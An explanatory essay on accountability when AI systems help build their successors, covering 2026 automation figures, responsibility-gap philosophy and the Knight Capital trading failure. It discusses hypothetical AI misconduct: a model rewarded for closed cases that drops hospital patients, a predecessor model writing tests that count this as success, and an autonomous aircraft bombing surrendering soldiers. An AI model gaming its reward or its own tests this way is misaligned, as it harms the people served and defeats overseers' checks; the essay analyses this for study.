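# Accountability and Agency When AI Systems Improve Themselves

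## What self-improving AI is, and what it means to hold someone to account

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement adds to the capacity to make the next one. It was a thought experiment for decades, but by 2026 the leading AI companies were using their own models to write code, run experiments and help train the next models. Accountability is an older subject, from law and political science. It is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator or board, that can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences.

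When an AI system causes harm, people look for someone who understood the system, could have acted in time and can answer for what happened. Such a person may be hard to find if an earlier AI system did much of the work of building it. The difficulty depends on how much of that work the earlier system did and who was checking it, so the facts about automation have to come first.

### From Good's machine to the surveys of 2026

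The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of self-improving AI in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine "could design even better machines", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the one before it, and the outcome depends on this. If each round yields half the gain of the previous round, for example, improvement levels off.

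Later writers narrowed down which improvements count. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2001 and 2007 writings on "seed AI" counted only changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, not those that raise its performance at some task. A chess program that practises against itself would not qualify, because it gets better at chess but not at writing chess programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the strictest version of the idea, is an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first formally proves that the rewrite is beneficial. Developers of today's language models have no such proofs, so they try a change and judge whether the result is better by a test, which determines what counts as better.

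Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, organise their survey of 1,250 papers around that dependence. They use "evaluator" for anything that turns a candidate into a quality signal, such as a proof checker, a test suite, another model acting as judge or a human rater. In bounded self-refinement, the system improves against a fixed evaluator outside itself. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement. A model that rewrites a program until it passes tests written by people is doing bounded self-refinement. If it also rewrites the tests, it moves towards open-ended recursive self-improvement. The difference matters for accountability because somebody chose the fixed tests, and a regulator can ask that person why.

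Nearly all of the surveyed papers study the bounded kind. On the open-ended kind, Chen and his co-authors find limits in every area that current evidence can measure: the loop needs some outside signal, models that train on their own output can degrade, and computing power runs short. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, accepts that research labour has diminishing returns and that some tasks resist automation, but it reads the preliminary evidence as suggesting that the feedback could overcome both and compress years of progress into months. The two sides disagree about how large and how fast the gains could be, but neither doubts that AI now takes part in building AI.

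The term "recursive self-improvement" has spread much faster than agreement about its meaning. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that a search of a large preprint archive on 17 October 2026 found 173 papers with the phrase in their title or abstract, 153 of them from 2026, including 55 from the first seventeen days of October. Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any feedback from AI on the improvement of models, while others mean AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously. In the looser sense, recursive self-improvement is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

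Self-improving AI need not be a single program that edits itself, though the phrase also suggests that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a feedback process, which can span several programs. Suppose model A writes training data and experiment code, a second model grades the results, a team picks the most promising ones, and the company trains model B, which then works on model C. No program has altered itself, and model A may be unchanged, but the whole arrangement of models, tools, data and staff has become better able to make the next model. Whether such an arrangement contains a "self" at all is a question for lawyers who want to make AI systems answerable in their own right. A, B and C are generations, meaning models in a series in which earlier ones helped to design, train or test later ones. Such a chain offers more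 places for a person to step in than a self-editing program would, but each of those people can also point to somebody else as responsible.

Automated AI research is AI research and engineering that AI systems do with varying amounts of human direction. It may or may not be recursive. A company could have a model do all its coding and still produce a new model that is no better at research than the last one.

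### Who checks each change

Chen and his co-authors sort self-improvement into three categories by who validates it. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as when an engineer reads an assistant's proposed code before merging it. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal determines which changes are kept in each round, and people audit the outcomes and decide whether to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

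Most published work sits in the middle, with a human on the loop. Suppose a system tries ten thousand variations overnight and gives an engineer the best twelve, with scores, in the morning. She can reject them all, so she has real power over what happens next. But she didn't see the other 9,988, and she may be unable to explain why the seventh variation beat the eighth. The labels record a person's position in the process but not how much she understood. An engineer who approves four hundred changes a day is formally in the loop, but she probably knows less about any one of them than a careful auditor on the loop would. The survey mentions another limitation of its scheme, which is that it takes the objective as given and so can't address whether the system was improving at the right thing.

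A company can also occupy several of these positions at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides its history into stages in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*. Until 2023 people wrote the code themselves. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files. In the last stage, agents would design and train their own successors. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the post, by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, while choosing which problems to work on remained the bottleneck.

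### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and a better one needs a list of what researchers do. The research group Epoch AI drew one up in June 2026 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the database of occupations that American economists use. It breaks the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's role in each from 0 to 5. At 2, the AI assists and a human mostly directs the work. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the output. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI's own staff call the ratings quite subjective.

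Anthropic used the same vocabulary for its headline figure. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). GovAI dates the figure to August and describes it as work that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision; five months earlier the share had been 1%. The figure counts tasks at level 4, not level 5, so people were still approving the output. It does not show how much faster the whole company moved, and the tasks Claude led may have been the easier ones.

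Anthropic published the figure voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure alongside measures of how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company allocates computing power, and includes a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company. One evaluator, METR, has already assessed the speed-up there, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative.

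Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) was more restrained, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were on the way to automation while humans remained involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Part of the conflict is about wording. The newspaper describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is self-improvement in the loose sense, and help with many steps need not speed up the whole process if the slowest step stays slow. Still, it is odd for one company to make both claims within two months. Outsiders have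 little evidence to settle the matter. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Independent tests are rarer, and the most detailed one points to a clear limit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that most earlier evaluations give an agent a number to raise. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, dispenses with Schmidhuber's proofs and keeps whichever rewritten coding agents score well on benchmarks. Real research also includes deciding what to measure, so the team took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the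 answers. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other called for a way to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model has drifted from the expected data. Those researchers wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had five days, later extended to six. It had a virtual machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of credit for the model and additional credit for graphics processors. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first paper scored 2 and the second scored 1, and both scores are rejections.

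The agents could handle the engineering, but they lacked judgement about the research itself. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with no human help, except that the researchers had to patch one software bug. (Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.) The agents started with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human authors, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their model budget. Over some fifteen rounds of revision, their own review tool never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with a different model and software, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra running in Codex,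 went wrong in much the same ways.

The experiment covered only two papers and five runs, including pilots. The graders knew they were reading a machine's work and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models were available by the time the paper came out, and the team planned to test them. The team also acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions; much of it may consist of improving metrics, which agents do well. Still, the experiment supports the view that in mid-2026 agents could carry out research, but people had to choose its direction and recognise when it had failed. Anthropic's 26% is consistent with this. As long as people keep that role, there is a human decision behind each new model that others can ask about.

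### What it means to answer for something

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, supplied the account of accountability that most later work uses. Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Examples include a minister before parliament and a surgeon before a disciplinary board. The consequences need not be formal or actually follow, but they must be possible. Bovens wanted a more precise meaning than the one in everyday praise, where "accountable" means little more than "well behaved".

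If any of these parts is missing, the result is weaker than accountability. A company that voluntarily posts a figure on its website has supplied information. However candid the post, the company has not been accountable in Bovens's sense unless others can question it about the figure and impose consequences for a bad answer.

Bovens also worried about how to identify the actor. In a large organisation, many people contribute to a result and no single person brings it about. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member alike, or each member for their own part. The last option is the fairest but needs the most information.

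Moral responsibility differs from accountability because it requires no forum. People are morally responsible for an outcome if they are fit targets of praise or blame for it. A man who poisons his uncle and is never suspected deserves blame, though he answers to nobody. Conversely, a minister may be accountable for a blunder by an official she had never met, and may have to explain it and resign, even if she is not to blame at all.

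Philosophers usually attach two conditions to blame, and both go back to Aristotle, who excused what people do under compulsion or in ignorance. The control condition requires that the responsible party could have influenced or prevented the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the party knew, or should have known, what its conduct could bring about. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but most people still blame him because he had control when he ordered the third whisky. Similarly, "I didn't know the brakes were worn" is a poor excuse from someone who never had them checked. People can also miss a warning they were given. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' self-reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts thought most damning, but these were mixed in among numerous minor ones. A supervisor could easily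 miss the serious objections in such a review. Whether she should have known about them depends on how many pages came before them and on who decided to give her that many.

The word "responsible" can mislead because it has several senses, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated in 1968 with a story about a sea captain. In a similar story, a storm is responsible for a shipwreck in the sense that it caused it. The captain was responsible for the ship's safety because that was his job, and he is responsible for its loss in the sense that he deserves blame, since he was drunk on the bridge. The shipping line is responsible for the cargo in the sense that it has to pay for it. An AI model can easily be responsible in the sense of having caused harm. But when a company's spokesman says that "the model was responsible", listeners may think the model deserves the blame, which benefits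 the company.

Whether a model could be responsible in the blaming sense depends on whether it has agency, the capacity to act for goals or reasons. Engineers use "agent" in a less demanding sense. Chen and colleagues use it to mean a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by observing its situation, choosing an action and repeating until it meets some stopping condition. Blame seems to require more, perhaps an ability to grasp why an action is wrong and to refrain for that reason, and philosophers dispute whether any AI system has it. Even if a system did, someone else could still be held to account for what it does, just as an employer can owe money for what an employee does.

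That last rule is one of three kinds of legal liability that often come up in arguments about AI. Negligence is the fault of failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed her such care, failed to take it and so caused the damage. This matches the knowledge condition fairly closely, because no one can take precautions against what no one could foresee. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868, a mill owner had to pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not personally been careless. Many countries now treat the makers of defective products in a similar way. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for the wrongs of another who acts on its behalf, as an employer does for staff, however carefully it chose and supervised them. It requires that somebody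 committed a wrong, which is a difficulty when software did the work.

### Four questions and a collapsed bridge

These distinctions come down to four questions that one can put to any harm:

1. Who acted?
2. Who could have known and controlled the outcome?
3. Who could demand an answer in time?
4. What consequence could follow?

Suppose a road bridge collapses during the morning rush, twelve years after it opened. Investigators find that a steel plate at one joint was half as thick as the load required.

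Several people played a part in the collapse. An engineer got a calculation wrong, and a colleague signed it off. A contractor built what the drawings showed. The road authority later added a lane, which added considerable weight. Three years before the collapse, an inspector photographed the plate, which had begun to bow, and filed the picture. This is a mild form of the problem of many hands, because each person left a record of what they did.

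The people involved differ in their knowledge and control. The calculation was a standard one, so the engineer and the colleague should both have caught the error, and either could easily have corrected it. The contractor probably had no reason to doubt the drawings. The inspector's responsibility is less clear. He had seen the bowing and could have asked for the bridge to close, but whether he should have understood what it meant depends on his training and on what the authority told him to look for. Investigators can establish all of this because, apart from the extra lane, the bridge that fell matches the drawings, and anyone competent can redo the calculation. There may be no equivalent calculation to redo for a model whose training data came largely from an earlier model.

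The road authority could have sought an answer in time by demanding the calculations before it opened the bridge, and with an inspection every two years it had several later chances to ask about that joint. The court, the official inquiry and the legislature are forums that act only after people have died. They can find out what happened and impose consequences, which matters a lot to the families and to users of other bridges, but they could not have prevented this collapse.

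The possible consequences differ for each party. The engineer was negligent and may lose her licence. Her firm is vicariously liable for her mistake and will owe far more than she could pay. The steelmaker would not face strict liability for defective products, because its plate was exactly what the drawings specified. The transport minister might resign despite having done nothing wrong. If the design firm closed in the bridge's ninth year and left no insurance, the families could win their case against it but collect nothing.

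## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

Investigators could name the people at fault for the collapsed bridge because anyone competent could redo the calculation. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this stops being possible once machines learn for themselves, and that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. "Responsibility gap" has since become the usual name for a case in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it.

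### Matthias's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. The makers of a learning machine do not write the rules it acts on, cannot read them off afterwards and cannot predict how they will change in use.
3. Nobody can make up for this by supervising the machine, because it often has more information than the supervisor or works too fast for her.
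4. So for some of the harm these machines do, nobody had enough control, and blaming anyone would be unjust.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, so it must find some way to deal with the gap.

People already apply the control requirement to ordinary machines. A manual sets out what a machine will do, and by switching it on the owner accepts responsibility for the result. Candles don't come with manuals, but everyone knows roughly how a candle should behave. So a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a rover through a Martian sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole through no fault of her own. Society then bears the loss.

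Matthias then gives the rover the ability to learn. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by comparing new ground with those pictures. If this rover falls into a hole, the technician can say that she gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and the code correct. The decision that led to the fall depended on what the rover had learned on Mars. Another of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it can't learn without making errors. Its maker may be able to prove that it will do well in the long run, but not on any particular day.

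According to Matthias, programmers lost control gradually. A conventional programmer writes every statement and can find and correct each mistake. The trainer of a neural network gets a large table of numbers that she can test but not read. If the network keeps learning in use, her tests go out of date. In genetic programming, which uses simulated evolution to produce computer programs, a machine writes even the code, and the designer has created "a machine that programs itself". This is the closest Matthias comes to discussing AI that builds AI, and he does not ask what happens if such a machine builds another.

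Two of his footnotes matter more than he allows. In one, he concedes that the maker of the lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but sets this aside as a different point. Most later replies start from that concession. In the other, he says that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, so he thinks such statistics don't help settle who is responsible. But rules of care seldom require guarantees. A surgeon can be careful or careless in deciding to operate, even though she cannot promise that the patient will survive.

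### Killer robots and the wish to punish

Matthias's examples are mostly small accidents, but Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) considers a war crime. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who it knows have laid down their weapons. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face the charge when the aircraft is autonomous.

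Sparrow rules out the programmers unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers of the risk, and a system that chooses for itself may do things they neither wanted nor predicted. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a better candidate, since an officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place. But artillery does not pick its targets, and the more the aircraft picks its own, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice. Sparrow also rejects punishing the aircraft, because punishment has to make the one punished suffer, and a machine cannot. He holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, so he concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons at all. Matthias, by contrast, assumed that people would go on using learning machines.

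Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but too young to bear the blame themselves. The comparison also counts against his argument, because most people do blame a man who gives a rifle to a ten-year-old. International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under fifteen, and prosecutors don't have to show that the recruiter controlled whom the child shot.

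In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher separated two problems that Matthias had treated as one. The first is that victims may go without compensation, because a court applying ordinary negligence rules may find that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. Legislators can solve this fairly easily with strict or vicarious liability, or with a public insurance fund. The second is punishment, which is harder to solve because an insurance fund cannot take it on.

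Danaher argues that the spread of robots will open a retribution gap, a desire to punish that has no deserving target. He reasons that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish, and many philosophers think they are right to do so. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm, so people will look for someone to punish among the robots and their makers. But often neither will deserve it.

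Danaher's argument depends mostly on the claim that the makers don't deserve punishment. He thinks punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. Machine learning can produce behaviour that the makers neither intended nor knowingly risked. Even where some link to them remains, he thinks their blame is too slight to match a grave harm, and it is shared among a large team. The victims still want someone punished, though nobody deserves it, and he worries that they will settle for a scapegoat or lose their trust in the law.

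### What makers and commanders chose

Daniel Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no responsibility gap because moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. Courts came to hold manufacturers liable for injuries they would once have treated as bad luck, which gives his view some support. But people can also extend responsibility too far. Danaher gives the example of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed in 1946 for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

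In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) accepts, unlike Tigard, that gaps may exist, but asks when they would occur. In his main example, an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot control or predict in any detail. She has not tried to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs argues that she is plainly to blame, however independently the vehicle acted. A gap can therefore occur only where nobody was careless or malicious. He thinks those who believe in gaps have yet to give an example of conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine did the damage, but not if an autonomous one did.

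Königs adds that gaps of this limited kind would be fairly harmless, since people could still expect blame for carelessness and so would have a reason to take care. Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Champagne may be right about how the term should be used, but Königs could make the same point without the word "gap".

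Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the claim that the commander lacks control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if she gives the order and does not occur if she doesn't. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs one particular column of surrendering soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances it might have bombed another target or none. But she does control whether there is a drone in the region that may bomb someone. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that picks one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but nobody would accept this as a defence.

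The commander may mean well, unlike the killer, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save a climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader may have decided correctly, but people can fairly ask her to justify the risk. As for knowledge, any commander knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong people, and armies test new ones to find out how often. This is a good reply to Sparrow, but it shows only that the commander can be answerable for taking the risk, not that she deserves blame. Himmelreich also leaves open how improbable a harm can be before she no longer controls whether it happens.

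Himmelreich also points out that three common beliefs about the case cannot all be true: that the commander did not control this particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for this bombing. He rejects the last and holds her responsible for the risk instead. Philosophers who favour "tracing" accept the last belief and look for an earlier act that she did control, just as the drunk driver controlled whether he drank his third whisky.

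A harsher view is that releasing an unpredictable machine is always reckless. Danaher thinks this is unfair, since nobody treats the makers of other useful devices that way. Matthias's examples suggest that whether the release is reckless depends on the machine. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, and whose designers made it err towards false alarms. They know that it will frighten some healthy people, and may well be right to release it. He also imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a child. There was little benefit in letting a toy discover new gaits in a family's living room, and somebody could have limited its speed.

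Alternatively, somebody could volunteer to be responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous devices do. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses more generally whether people can become responsible for harm done by AI simply by saying that they are. A court or parliament could question the volunteer, and she could resign or pay. It is harder to see how volunteering could make her guilty of something she neither did nor foresaw.

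### More than one gap

Some of this disagreement is about what "responsible" means. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. Their example is an avoidable crash involving an automated driving system that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
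- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own conduct to others, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, because its discretion has moved to technical experts, often in private companies.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

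Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" who looked only at culpability. They also argue that "deflationists", by dismissing the problem, underrate both the novelty of AI and the other responsibility gaps. They point out that a large bureaucracy can produce such gaps without any learning machine. They propose designing whole organisations, not just the software, for meaningful human control.

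The division is useful because one gap can occur without the others. A doctor who relies on a well-tested program may be blameless and still unable to explain her diagnosis. If an engineer never thought about his duty to prevent harm, there is an active responsibility gap, but there may be no culpability gap, because he should have thought about it. A company can also owe an explanation without being at fault, as a minister can when an official blunders. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman 2021) describes the view that people can likewise be accountable for their pets and machines without being at fault.

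*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, an American defence institute in Hawaii, rejects the idea that opaque algorithms erase accountability. It argues that human decisions in war have always been opaque, whereas an AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, which others can use to hold the commander to account. The real problem is that the commander has to judge beforehand how the system will behave, without the record a court would have afterwards. That behaviour may be too hard to predict, and prediction may become harder still when one AI system designs another.

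### When one model designs the next

These writers all assume that people designed the machine, even if they could not foresee what it would learn. Suppose instead that a company's directors test model A, approve it and put it in charge of developing its successor. A writes the training data for model B, decides what to reward and picks the best of several hundred trial runs. B then does the same for C. The company sells C to a group of hospitals to manage their appointments. C closes difficult cases to keep waiting times down, and two patients die. Investigators trace this behaviour to B's training plan, which rewarded C for every case it closed.

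The directors seem to pass Himmelreich's test of control. C would not have existed without their approval, so they controlled whether the company ran a process that might produce a harmful model. But they would also pass if C had been the fiftieth generation instead of the third, so the test does not distinguish a near risk from a remote one. The directors might fail the test if another team would have approved much the same project a week later, because the risk would then have existed without their order. Himmelreich avoids this difficulty by assuming that no two commanders are in charge of the same area, but most companies do not divide authority that clearly.

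Knowledge is a bigger problem. A commander can ask how often the drone failed on the test range. The directors could test A, but neither C nor the reward that spoiled it existed yet. They could know that something might go wrong, as with any project, but they could hardly know that a model two generations later would drop sick people from a list.

Whoever examined B before it started on C was better placed, because she had B's plan in front of her and could have stopped it. If the reward for closed cases was on the plan's first page, she is like the colleague who signed off the bridge engineer's mistake. If it was one of thirty thousand settings, she may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask. Sparrow noticed a smaller version of this problem in fighter aircraft, where a computer interprets the sensor data and shows the pilot which objects are probably hostile. The pilot decides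 whether to shoot, but he relies on decisions the computer has already made.

If nobody examined B at all, somebody decided not to have it examined. This counts against the view that automation removes responsibility. When the directors remove the reviewers, they leave fewer people who could be at fault but make their own fault easier to identify.

The team that sold C to the hospitals had the most direct control. In one respect its task was easier than that of the maker of Matthias's lift, which keeps learning after it is installed. If C stopped learning before its release, the team could test the same model that the hospitals would use. The danger is that B also wrote the tests, and that they too counted a closed case as a success. A team that relied only on those tests skipped an obvious precaution. The hospitals also had some control, since their staff might have noticed that patients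 were disappearing from the list. A, B and C all helped to cause the deaths, but Sparrow, Danaher and Himmelreich do not think that such machines can bear the blame.

The example partly answers Königs's challenge. An engineer who signs off a bridge without checking the calculation deserves blame, but a reviewer who approves B without reading the ten million documents that A wrote to train it does not, because nobody could read them all. Königs could reply that it was careless to build something nobody could check. The directors would then be to blame if it was unreasonable to start building it.

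Some invented numbers illustrate how fast the directors' foresight could run out. Suppose careful people who study one generation have probability *p* of foreseeing the relevant traits of the next, and that success at each step is independent of success at the others. The probability of foreseeing the traits through *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.9, this probability is 0.81 for the two steps from A to C and 0.59 for five steps, and it falls below one half at the seventh. If *p* is 0.99, it doesn't fall below one half until the 69th step, so the conclusion depends heavily on the invented value of *p*.

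The remaining 0.41 after five steps is the probability of at least one surprise, not of harm, since most surprises may be harmless or even welcome. The steps are also probably not independent. If every generation shares the same blind spot, the predictions tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of five steps without a surprise could be as high as 0.9. If no two surprises ever occur in the same five steps, it could be as low as 0.5. More importantly, the calculation assumes that nobody examines the models in between. People who examine each generation before letting it build the next only have to predict one step ahead. They will still be wrong one time in ten, but they have a chance to discover the surprise before the next model inherits it.

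The directors could do this calculation before they approve A. They would learn how little they know about C, though not what C will be like, and they could act on that uncertainty. Matthias was right that such a figure guarantees nothing, but it can show that checking B is worth the delay. Directors who skipped the check would find it harder to plead ignorance.

### Whether the decision to start is enough

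In a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harm from autonomous systems, Porter traces responsibility back through delegation to the human principals. This works for a chain of models because the directors' decision to start the process stays on record however many generations follow, and a court or regulator always has somebody to question. In that sense, their decision closes the responsibility gap.

Blaming the directors requires more than showing that they started the process. The researchers who invented the type of neural network that A, B and C all use also started it, and without them C would not have existed. Nobody blames them, because their decision was not wrong when they made it. So the directors deserve blame only if they did something wrong, such as skipping a test, ignoring a warning or leaving no way to stop the process. Tracing blame back to an earlier decision also requires a fault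 in that decision. The drunk driver is to blame because he knew, when he ordered the whisky, that he had a car to drive.

The directors could use Matthias's fifth step to defend themselves, by arguing that society needs the machine and no simpler one would do. This argument is plausible for a rover on Mars but weaker for the directors, because people designed the training of earlier models and could have kept doing so, though more slowly. The directors may reply that a rival would have gone ahead anyway, which explains the pressure on them, but they still had a choice.

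Even a faulty decision may not justify blame in proportion to the harm. Suppose the directors of two companies skip the same check on the same evidence. One company's third model misfiles some invoices, and the other's lets two patients die. Unless one group had reason to expect its model to end up in hospitals, the two groups differ only in luck. Philosophers disagree about whether such luck can make a person more blameworthy. If it can't, the blame has to match the risk as the directors could have judged it at the time, and in a long chain that risk may have looked far smaller than the eventual harm. Danaher's point about large teams also applies, because the slight carelessness of forty people does not make any one of them guilty of manslaughter.

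Himmelreich suggests that the standard of knowledge rises with the stakes, so a team that sells C to hospitals needs better tests than a team that sells it to an accounts office. By this standard, the sellers may deserve serious blame, while the directors may deserve less because they approved only a general-purpose model two generations earlier.

Strict liability could still make the company pay for the whole harm. The families would then be compensated, but there might be no one they could justly punish as severely as they wanted. If they insisted on blaming someone, they would most likely choose the reviewer who approved B, because her name is on the form.

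## Knight Capital: forty-five minutes of automated trading

The reviewer who approved model B had more settings than she could read, but people can also lose control of a machine they could understand, because it works faster than they do. This happened to Knight Capital, a brokerage in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, on the morning of 1 August 2012. The software at fault did not learn, and anyone who had read its code closely could have predicted what it would do, so the case shows the effect of speed more or less on its own.

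The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, published the details fourteen months later in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### The eighth server

Knight sent orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split a customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for SMARS so its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new code, the programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.

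Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on after that, it would send child orders indefinitely.

Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the SMARS servers in stages but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked his work. Knight had no written procedure for deploying code to SMARS, although other groups in the firm had their own procedures.

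On 1 August, at about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. They gave the firm nearly an hour and a half of warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades over roughly 45 minutes, an average of about 1,500 a second. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy.

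Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The positions were building up in an account that Knight had given a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the flow of orders. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and gave no alarms. It also didn't display the limits, so whoever watched it had to remember them. If nearly all the unwanted shares went through this account, its position grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. At that morning's average pace, it would have reached $2 million in less than a second.

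Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code, an obvious possible cause, from the seven servers that were working correctly. This left the old code active on those servers, and they began to malfunction like the eighth.

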